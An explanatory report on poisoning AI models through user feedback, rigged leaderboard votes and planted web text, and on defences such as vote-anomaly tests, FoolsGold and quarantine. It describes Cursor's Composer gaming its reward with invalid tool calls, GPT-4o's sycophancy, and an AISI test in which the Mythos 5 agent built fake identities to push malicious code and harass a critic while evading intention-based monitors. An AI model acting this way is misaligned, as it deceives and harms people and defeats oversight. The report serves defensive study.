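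Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model much faster. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns programmers' reactions into scores and releases a new version as often as every five hours, provided it passes automated tests. In a comparison test with users, the retrained model drew 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

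Five hours leaves little time for people to investigate suspicious feedback. A model can also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring without any hostile user. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures did not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples. In a post about its code-completion model, Cursor called such frequent retraining on users' reactions unusual among developers.

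### Thumbs-up ratings and the April 2025 failure

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic with no attacker involved. The company scores responses with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

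A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen even when every user rates honestly. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total score, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a later account, which it called an early assessment, the company said each change to the model had looked beneficial individually. It didn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

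OpenAI's checks before release are at least as relevant to deliberate attacks. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the kind of signal that had helped distort the model also helped it pass. False ratings could likewise distort a model and then help it pass a trial, although few members of a hostile group would be likely to end up in a small one.

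OpenAI dealt with the problem by restoring an earlier version of the whole model, which took about 24 hours. Stack Overflow can cancel a single vote, but OpenAI had to give up the update's improvements along with its faults.

### Tay, and a study of helpers and trolls

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Within hours, Tay was repeating users' racially charged remarks and then producing its own. A company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

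Tay is a clear case of brigading against an AI system, but it is weaker evidence about feedback poisoning, because a bot can immediately repeat an insult without learning anything from it. The case is also a poor guide to the models of 2026, because their developers generally test a new version before releasing it.

Six years later, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) studied how a chatbot could learn from helpful users while ignoring hostile ones. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they trained a program to recognise unsafe language from messages that simulated users had labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels.

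To find bad labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. They could then remove single messages whose labels disagreed with the models' predictions, remove everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both. The table shows the final program's error rate, which would be about 50% if it guessed.

| Method | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who label everything "safe" | Trolls who label at random | Trolls who submit disguised abuse as "safe" |
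|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Judge single messages | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Judge whole users | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Judge both | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Remove every bad label, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Used alone, judging a user's whole record did worse against ordinary trolls than judging single messages, because it threw away the correct labels of part-time trolls and missed bad labels from users it kept. Combining the two methods was clearly better in most settings. When there were no trolls, however, the combination removed some honest data and raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

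None of the filters worked better than no filter when trolls submitted only disguised abuse and labelled it safe. The researchers suggest this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. When the filter assessed messages individually, only 29% of those it flagged came from trolls. The filter that assessed whole users flagged only trolls' messages and caught 63% of them, but the final program still made more errors than it did with no filter.

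Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. Combining each message's score with the average for the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than judging each message alone. This supports using a person's record, but the test looked for rude or useless messages rather than false ratings. Another limitation is that half of the users in the main experiment were trolls, far more than a developer would normally expect.

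These filters could misclassify an honest expert as a troll. If the model's answers repeat an error that most users believe, the person who keeps correcting it will disagree with them most often.

### Teaching a model falsehoods with ratings

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested whether ratings could change what a model states as fact. Their attacker is an ordinary user, who can send messages and rate responses but can't write the responses. The attacker therefore has to get the model to state a falsehood at least some of the time, and upvote those responses. Training on those ratings then makes the model more likely to state the falsehood.

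Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about the same size. They assembled the ratings themselves, without going through a live service, and used a public data set as a stand-in for honest users' feedback. The table gives the main results. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a true and a false statement, or between safe and insecure code.

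| Target of the false ratings | Test | Bad examples | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | None | 5% |
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | None | 34% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100, plus 10,000 clean ones | 73% |
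| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented facts and false news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | No clear change |
| Invented facts and false news | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but it left the model choosing the true and false options about equally often on average, as it would by guessing. The 65% figure came from a version of the attack in which the attacker's conversations were closer to the researchers' later questions.

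For comparison, the researchers also put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. The attack through ratings was considerably weaker, especially on open-ended questions.

The false ratings barely affected the model's general abilities. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only such scores would see nothing wrong.

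The financial stories were plausible falsehoods about well-known subjects, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500. The model endorsed some of them even without bad examples, because small models often make mistakes on vague financial questions. In the most diluted test, the attack raised its endorsement rate from 34% to 73%.

### Why the number mattered more than the share

In that diluted test, bad examples made up about 1% of the data, compared with 10% in the standard test, yet success fell only from 80.7% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because the bad examples all push the model in the same direction, while most honest feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

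Suppose one number measures how strongly the model favours the false story. Each of the 100 bad examples raises it by 1, for a total of 100. The 10,000 clean examples are about recipes, poems and so on, and each moves the number up or down by 0.01 at random. These changes mostly cancel out, so together they typically move the number by about 1.

In a poll, 100 dishonest answers among 10,100 could change the result by only about one percentage point, because everyone answers the same question. But user feedback is spread over an enormous number of questions, so an attacker who picks an obscure one may face almost no opposition, however many honest users the service has. Similarly, Ju and colleagues' filters may have failed against disguised abuse partly because no honest user had labelled anything like it.

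The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and it depends on two conditions, one of which is that honest users say little about the targeted fact. If a thousand honest users had rated answers about the same share index, their ratings would presumably have pushed the other way. A widely discussed fact may therefore be much safer than the name of a minor official.

The other condition is that every bad example gets into training at full weight. A developer who trained on a random 2,000 of the 10,100 examples would include only about 20 of the attacker's. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's effect became statistically significant at 100 bad examples, so 20 might achieve little, but the developer would also throw away four-fifths of the honest feedback.

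One determined person could easily submit a hundred ratings, and a group could do so even more easily. If the ratings all came from one account and supported one claim, they would be about as conspicuous as the lopsided votes in the Stack Overflow concentration test. Dividing them among a hundred accounts would hide that pattern.

### How far the results apply

The open-ended results matter most for ordinary use, since people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. The attack on facts was weak on open-ended questions. Even when half of 10,000 examples were bad, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time, and a public service is unlikely to receive half its feedback from one attacker.

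Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 bad examples, the model omitted a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace what it knows with something new. Existing programs often omit this check, whereas nobody had written about the invented animal. A developer could also find this fault with a simple automatic search, which would not work for a false statement about history.

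The size of the effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. Another common method, DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With DPO, the reported figures were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended questions. The researchers reasonably conclude that the weakness isn't specific to one method, but they also call the effects comparable, even though they were much smaller with DPO.

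Hillel and colleagues tested two small models without any of the private safeguards that a commercial developer might use. They also got GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, to state the falsehoods in 43% of 150 attempts. But they couldn't retrain GPT-5 on ratings, so this shows only that the first step works on it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much one false rating affects a model such as ChatGPT or Claude.

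### When a model's answer and its behaviour differ

A separate experiment helps explain why multiple-choice results changed so much more than open-ended ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", written as ordinary text rather than ratings. After 1,000 statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons.

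The researchers then had the models use the same facts in a game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which groups of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule picked one of eight city cards from those answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements. A direct test can therefore show an almost complete change in a fact when the model's use of it has changed only slightly.

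In a test with 500 statements per fact, one model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 game decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. Later training on the truth restored the models' answers but did not repair their decisions. A developer who discovers a false correction and retrains the model therefore can't confirm the repair just by asking the question again.

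Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the model said there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. It sometimes repeated the story without the number, so a search of its answers for "183" would miss those cases.

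### Rigged votes on AI leaderboards

False ratings on a public leaderboard change a model's ranking but not the model itself. Chatbot Arena, the best-known such leaderboard, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's operators to study how someone could rig the votes and what it would cost to prevent this.

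A simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy, even though models are kept anonymous to prevent people from voting for a favourite. The researchers simulated attacks using 1.67 million past votes. Moving a high-ranked model by one place typically took fewer than 1,000 rigged votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, while a model near the bottom could rise four places with 381 because it had received fewer genuine votes.

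*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's ranking. Both studies used simulations. Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard.

#### A test for suspicious voters

Huang and colleagues' test assumes that honest users mostly agree about which models are better. For each vote, the site estimates from past data the probability that an honest user would have made the same choice. It multiplies these probabilities together and calculates:

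T = −2 × ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

A high T means an unusual voting record. The site simulates many honest voters and flags a real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as high.

Suppose users vote on ten pairs, and honest users prefer the stronger model in each pair 80% of the time. A user who picks the stronger model eight times has a T of about 10, while one who picks the weaker model seven times has a T of about 24. Only about 0.09% of honest voters would score that high, so the test flags the second user.

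A 1% limit on false positives is still risky on a large site. The voting data covered 477,322 users, so the test could flag nearly 4,800 innocent people if the site applied it to all of them. Some would have unusual needs, such as someone who writes only in Persian and has good reason to prefer a model that most English speakers dislike. The users had also cast only 3.5 votes each on average, so the test would have little data on each person. An attacker who imitated that average would need about 900 accounts to cast 3,127 votes.

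The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent from a comparison. But it missed those who followed the public ranking in those comparisons, because their voting records looked normal.

The researchers' remedy was to publish a slightly inaccurate ranking and keep the accurate one private. An attacker who copies the public ranking also copies its errors. Suppose honest users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but the published ratings imply the reverse. A voter following the published ratings is about 26 times as likely as an honest voter to pick B in 14 of 20 comparisons. With enough deliberate errors, the site could detect attackers who copied the ranking.

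As the researchers added more noise, detection improved, but models moved further from their true places on the leaderboard. Readers use the site to find out which model is better, so large errors would defeat its purpose.

#### The price of each defence

Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack by adding the price of the necessary accounts, a cost for each action, and the one-off cost of learning to recognise the chosen model. Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions are nearly free, so the total would be about $440. The table compares ways to raise this cost.

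| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Require a login with an email address, phone number or social media account | Must pay for each extra account | Some may behave differently without anonymity |
| Limit the actions per account | Needs more accounts | Heavy users reach the limit |
| Require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots | Pays a solving service for each action | Voting takes longer |
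| Ignore or discount votes on repeated questions | Pays about $2.20 for each new question | Votes on common questions count for less |
| Publish a noisy ranking | Becomes easier to detect | The ranking is less accurate |

The small charge for each new question adds up because the site picks models at random, so an attacker must ask many questions before the right model appears. In the simulation, raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 206,000 questions, which would cost about $453,000 at $2.20 each. Moving it up one place took 18,000 questions, or about $40,000.

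An attacker who owns the model could avoid most of this expense, for example by marking its output to make it easy to recognise. This defence may therefore be least likely to deter a company promoting its own product. Huang and colleagues also concede that nobody can fully stop a rich attacker, who could hire people to vote.

Chatbot Arena already had some protections, including bot detection and usage limits, so the $440 attack was never possible in practice. At the time of the study, it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

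### Text planted on the web

People can influence a model without using its feedback buttons. OpenAI says its training data includes public forums and blog posts, after filtering out spam and other unwanted material. False claims can therefore reach a model through the same kinds of public discussion that sockpuppets already try to manipulate.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would get into pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. The study found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 web pages it examined. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and about 5.5% of those then survived developers' quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

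The researchers point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection, 0.067%. The comparison is slightly misleading, because an attacker would have to attempt a comment on every page in the collection to reach 0.13%. It is more useful to estimate the effort needed to plant a fixed number of documents. The researchers cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase. At a rate of 0.13%, getting that many into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. A program could do that, but it would leave many similar comments that website owners could notice.

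Graf and colleagues measured the effect on models by training several small ones on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The models became more likely to favour the promoted company. Later training to follow instructions removed much of the effect, particularly in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial ones. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments human moderators would have deleted.

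## Which detection signals carry over to a model that learns from corrections

An AI developer that suspects a campaign of false corrections can look up roughly the same data that checkusers and Stack Overflow's staff rely on, and sometimes more. But the corrections aren't made on a shared page, post or note where the developer could catch people acting together, and outsiders don't see them. The table compares the six families of signal. Its verdicts and its entries for a model's operator are inferences from the platform cases and have not been tested on a developer's real feedback.

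| Signal | What the platforms observe | What a model's operator would observe | Innocent causes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technical data | Wikipedia: IP addresses and browser details. Stack Overflow: links between accounts, by undisclosed checks. X: a verified phone number | Logins, addresses, devices and perhaps payment details | Families, offices, mobile networks | Carries over |
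| Shared timing and targets | Wikipedia: edits to one page. Stack Overflow: bursts of votes on one person's posts. X: ratings of the same notes | Corrections of the same claim, once grouped | News, a product recall, a class exercise | Carries over with changes |
| Concentration on one beneficiary | Wikipedia: many articles that promote one subject. Stack Overflow: votes for one author. X: notes removed from one party's posts | Corrections that favour one company, party or person | Fans, or customers with the same complaint | Carries over with changes |
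| Similar writing or content | Wikipedia: comments and edit summaries. Stack Overflow: near-identical questions and answers. X: identical notes | Often only a thumbs-down, otherwise text that an AI may have written | People quoting the same notice | Fails |
| Account history | Wikipedia: public edits. Stack Overflow: posts and reputation. X: past ratings | Past ratings and private conversations, if the operator keeps them linked | Newcomers, and experts who rarely give feedback | Carries over with changes |
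| Effects on outcomes | Wikipedia: a debate that suddenly shifts. Stack Overflow: reputation that grows too fast. X: notes that disappear | The model's answers before and after training | A fact that really changed | Carries over with changes |

Technical data carries over most easily, because someone who runs twenty chatbot accounts from one laptop leaves much the same traces as someone who runs twenty Wikipedia accounts. It doesn't help detect recruits on either platform, because they use their own laptops.

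Similar writing does not carry over as a signal, partly because a click on a thumbs-down button contains no text. When users do explain their feedback, the operator will have grouped them because they make the same claim, so counting that similarity again as evidence of coordination would be circular.

The last family of signals may work better for a model than for a website. A developer can train one copy of a model with the suspicious corrections and one without, then compare their answers, much as X rescores notes without a group of correlated raters. The corrections hardly matter if the answers barely differ, but if they differ a lot, the developer still has to find out who is right.

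### Corrections have no shared target

Every vote on Stack Overflow is tied to a specific post, and every Community Notes rating on X is tied to a specific note. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so 300 people who dispute the same fact may be responding to 300 different texts. One might say the answer is out of date, another might supply a new figure, and a third might give a thumbs-down to an answer that contains a dozen facts. The operator has to work out which claim each person wants to change before it can count how many people dispute the same one.

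Mistakes in grouping corrections can hide a campaign. Suppose the operator investigates any claim that draws 50 corrections in a week. If its software splits 300 corrections to one claim into 30 groups of ten because people worded them differently, nobody investigates. If it puts every complaint about a medicine's dose into one group, it mixes people who say the limit rose with people who say it fell. Corrections in a usable group must share the old answer, the proposed new one, and conditions such as the country and the type of patient.

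The operator should probably also group claims by who would gain from them, as Grnrchst did when checking every article about Woodard. A company that wanted to harm a competitor might spread its corrections over twenty facts, with only a few corrections to each. Grouping claims this way helps less when nobody obviously gains, as may be the case with a wrong dose.

Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to detect manipulation. A volunteer found the Woodard network, and journalists found the five British accounts, by reading public records. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot sees only their own conversation and can't tell whether 299 others have complained. An operator could publish a list of claims that had drawn a sudden surge of corrections, without publishing the conversations. A pharmacist might then spot a mistake, but the list would also show attackers how their campaign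 was going.

### Three hundred reports of a new maximum dose

Suppose a model gives the maximum daily dose of a hypothetical medicine as 4 grams, and in one week 300 users tell it that the limit is now 3 grams. The regulator may have just lowered the limit, or somebody may want the medicine to look more dangerous than it is. The table shows what the operator might expect to see in each case.

| Signal | After a real announcement | During a campaign |
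|---|---|---|
| Technical data | Mostly separate connections, with clusters at hospitals and pharmacies | Shared connections if one person runs the accounts, separate ones if the users are recruits |
| Timing and targets | A sharp rise after the notice | A sharp rise after the appeal |
| Beneficiary | Patients, and incidentally the maker of a rival medicine | Perhaps the maker of a rival medicine |
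| Writing and content | Many people quote the notice | Many people repeat the appeal, or an AI rewords it for them |
| Account history | Many people who have never corrected the model before | New accounts, or old accounts with little feedback |
| Effect on the model | It would say 3 grams | It would say 3 grams |

Timing and agreement are nearly useless for distinguishing a campaign from a response to a real announcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 60% chance of producing a burst this large and this unanimous. An operator who thought the two equally likely before the burst should still think so afterwards. Even if a campaign had an 80% chance of producing it, the probability of a campaign would rise only from 50% to 57%. A burst from 3,000 users would be no more informative than one from 300 if a campaign and an announcement were equally likely to produce a burst of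 either size.

Technical data can be more revealing. If 250 of the 300 accounts submitting a correction to a drug's maximum dose used one rented server, the operator would have good reason to discard their submissions. But the operator still wouldn't know the correct dose, because someone might use fake accounts to publicise a real announcement. Separate connections wouldn't confirm the dose either, since a recruited crowd would also have separate connections.

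#### Checking the source

The operator can look for the announcement in the regulator's records and check that it covers the same product, country and type of patient. Suppose this check finds a notice 95% of the time when the limit has changed, and 1% of the time when it hasn't, because the checker misreads something else, such as a notice about a different tablet. If the odds of a real change were even before the check, finding a notice raises the probability to 99%, and finding nothing lowers it to about 5%.

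Counting supportive web pages would be a poor substitute for checking the regulator's records, because a campaign could publish many pages repeating a false dose but would find it much harder to get that dose into the records. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. They infer that the network is aimed at programs that collect text for AI training.

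Schroeder and colleagues recommend that social media platforms look for inauthentic coordination instead of judging what posts say, so that no central authority has to decide what is true. That is sensible for a platform, which can leave a dispute unresolved, but it works less well for a chatbot, because a person who asks for the maximum dose of a drug expects a number.

#### Asking qualified reviewers

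A notice may also need interpreting. Perhaps the new limit applies only to people who weigh less than 50 kilograms, and the 300 sincere users left that out. The operator could ask five pharmacists to read the notice and the proposed correction, without telling them how many users had complained. If each pharmacist is right 90% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. That figure would be lower if they all consulted the same outdated handbook.

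The operator chooses the reviewers, so a campaign can't simply send its supporters. X's solicited ratings work the same way, but X asks ordinary contributors. A random 1% of the 300 users would be three people, possibly none of whom know about medicines.

Reviewers cost money and source checks take time, so an operator could hardly do this for every disputed fact. Many disputes also have no equivalent of a regulator. Waiting can also be unsafe, because if the limit really has fallen, the model will recommend too high a dose until somebody finishes checking. In the meantime, the operator could have the model tell users that the limit may have changed and suggest asking a pharmacist, which doesn't require retraining.

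### What a hundred false corrections would cost

Limiting how many corrections each account can make may make a campaign more expensive, though perhaps not by much. Hillel and colleagues found a statistically significant effect at 100 bad examples. Suppose that 100 are enough and that the operator accepts at most three corrections of any one claim from each account. The attacker then needs 34 accounts. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of a phone-verified X account at about $3 a month, so 34 would cost about $102 a month.

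If the operator counts only a random 1% of accounts, the attacker needs about 3,400 accounts, costing $10,200, to have 34 that count on average. There is still a 48% chance that fewer than 34 count. For a 95% chance of having at least 34, the attacker would need about 4,400 accounts, costing $13,200.

All of these figures rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- The 100 examples come from tests on a small model. If a commercial model needed 1,000, the attacker would need 334 accounts, for $1,002 without sampling and $100,200 with it.
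- The $3 is an estimate for X, and applying it to an AI service is an inference. Accounts that needed only an email address would presumably cost less. If the operator counted feedback only from people with a $20 subscription, 34 accounts would cost $680.
- The attacker pays for one month and does the work for free, and the operator doesn't detect any of the accounts.
- The operator recognises the same claim in different words. If its software splits one claim into five, each account can contribute 15 corrections, and the attacker needs only seven accounts.
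- The operator draws a new sample for each claim and keeps it secret.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker pays for accounts, but recruits may cost nothing. The Telegram channel that asked its followers to vote down a note on X had more than 160,000 subscribers, and 3,400 is about 2% of that.

Sampling hurts honest users as well. If 20 pharmacists correct a mistake about a rarely used medicine, a 1% sample has an 82% chance of including none of them. X avoids this by using its sample only as a check on the full set of ratings.

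### FoolsGold and the problem of honest agreement

Another defence keeps every account but gives less weight to those that push the model in the same direction. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces one such method, FoolsGold, for federated learning. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's internal numbers. The server combines the updates without seeing the data.

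Fake participants can do a lot of damage in this arrangement. Fung and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each of whom had images of a different digit. They then added attackers who labelled images of 1 as 7. One attacker caused the model to misclassify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. The two attackers outnumbered the only honest participant who had images of 1, and the other nine had no correctly labelled 1s to offset the attack.

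FoolsGold relies on the idea that fake participants share a goal, so their updates will resemble each other more than honest ones do. It works as follows:

1. Add up each participant's updates over time, because single updates vary a lot by chance.
2. Measure how closely each pair of totals points in the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Find each participant's highest similarity to anyone else.
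4. Reduce the similarity between an honest-looking participant and a suspicious one, so that the first isn't punished for a chance resemblance. Fung and colleagues call this "pardoning".
5. Set each participant's weight to 1 minus their highest remaining similarity, and rescale the weights so that the largest is 1.
6. Push weights near either end of the scale towards 0 or 1.

Suppose two fake participants have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest one has a similarity of 0.30 to one of them. Pardoning multiplies the 0.30 by 0.30/0.95, reducing it to about 0.09. The honest participant gets a weight of 0.91 and the fakes get 0.05 each. Rescaling makes these 1 and about 0.055, and the last step reduces the fakes' weights to zero.

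In the largest test, 990 fake participants tried to overpower ten honest ones, and FoolsGold prevented the attack. An earlier defence, Multi-Krum, can withstand at most 33% attackers. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, who resembles no other participant. In one such test, on network intrusion data, it also wrongly penalised an honest participant for colluding with the attacker.

An attacker who knows the method can make the fake updates less alike, but Fung and colleagues point out that this makes the updates less effective at steering the model.

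#### When honest people want the same change

FoolsGold relies on honest contributors' updates differing enough to be told apart. Fung and colleagues tested this by giving participants increasingly similar sets of images, and the attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Honest updates stayed distinguishable because each participant trained on random batches of many images.

This result probably wouldn't extend to factual corrections. If the regulator had lowered the dose, 300 honest users would all want to replace 4 grams with 3, and the update from each user's correction would closely resemble the other 299. If the similarity were 0.95, FoolsGold would treat these users like the two fakes above and reduce their influence to zero, provided that other users were contributing on unrelated subjects. The study didn't test this case, but the prediction follows fairly directly from the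 formula.

An operator could reduce the problem by looking for agreement across several unrelated claims. Three hundred people who correct one dose have probably read the same news. If the same 300 also correct the founding date of a minor company and the name of a Peruvian official, a shared news story is a much less likely explanation. X's correlated-rater detection uses this kind of evidence. The method works only if a campaign reuses its accounts and the operator tracks what each user has corrected.

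The method is also hard to scale. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises it for comparing every pair of participants, and a million users would form about 500 billion pairs. Comparing only people who correct the same claim would take far less computation, since 300 users form 44,850 pairs, but it would miss the agreement across claims that makes the evidence stronger.

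### Fake accounts run by an AI agent

In July 2026, an AI agent used its own sockpuppets against a real person without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a security challenge on a simulated network, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

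SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent used a sockpuppet to try to discredit him. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, citing AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, reports that the agent also timed further fake endorsements to look like independent feedback. The maintainer rejected the code.

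The incident is useful evidence about what happens to the detection signals when an AI operates the accounts, although it did not involve training on corrections and the conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, most of them less serious than this incident.

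Timing became a less reliable signal because the agent planned it, and writing style probably became less reliable too. But every endorsement favoured the same piece of code, so the beneficiary was obvious. AISI dates the activity to 25–28 July, so any accounts the agent created for it were only a few days old. Technical data was also a useful signal, though not in the usual way. The agent routed traffic through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, and AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through it.

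AISI also found that agents in separate runs had discovered one another through public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. This makes it harder for an investigator to tell who is behind a group of accounts, because no human controlled these accounts and the agents hadn't started with a common plan.

The people who stopped the attack could see the code and the comments. A chatbot's feedback system has no equivalent of Demir because no other user sees the false corrections, and this is perhaps the most worrying difference between the two settings.

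#### Why the agent's own reasoning is weak evidence

If an AI agent gave false feedback, its developer might hope to find the plan in the agent's written reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) casts doubt on this. The researchers replayed the incident with simulated responses. Just before the attack, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person.

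Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 such edits. By then, it usually said when asked separately that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

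The models mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 also often argued, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. A monitor that looked for stated bad intentions could therefore miss an attack.Safer monitoring would look at what the agent did, such as opening a second account to praise its own work.

#### How common AI-run campaigns are

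*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes campaigns run by AI from those in which people direct fake personas and use AI to write for them. The paper defines a "malicious AI swarm" as several agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to reactions and pursue a common goal with some independence. It finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

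Over the long run, a swarm of AI agents would weaken account history more than any other detection signal. Keeping up 34 believable accounts for a year is tedious for a person, but an AI agent can do it cheaply. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. They therefore think technical defences should aim to make attacks costlier and riskier, not prevent them all. On that view, phone numbers and payments should remain more useful signals than writing or timing, because an AI agent still has to obtain them.

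### Undoing a vote, an edit and a trained change

Stack Overflow can cancel 40 fraudulent upvotes on answers by removing 40 records and subtracting 400 points. A Wikipedia editor can restore an earlier version of an article, although copies of the false statement may survive elsewhere, as the mentions of Woodard did. Deleting a chatbot's stored memory of one user's correction is similarly simple.

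A change made by training is much harder to remove. Training on a rating slightly alters many of the model's internal numbers, and later training starts from the altered values. Suppose one of these numbers starts at 0, and each correction moves it halfway to a target. A false correction with a target of 1 moves it to 0.5, and an honest one with a target of 0.8 then moves it to 0.65. Without the false correction, the number would have ended at 0.4. Subtracting the false correction's original change of 0.5 from 0.65 gives 0.15 instead of 0.4.

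#### Quarantine

The operator can avoid the problem by holding back suspicious corrections until someone checks them. If it collected a million ratings in the week of the 300 dose corrections, holding back those 300 would delay 0.03% of that week's data. Even a company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, could keep learning from the rest.

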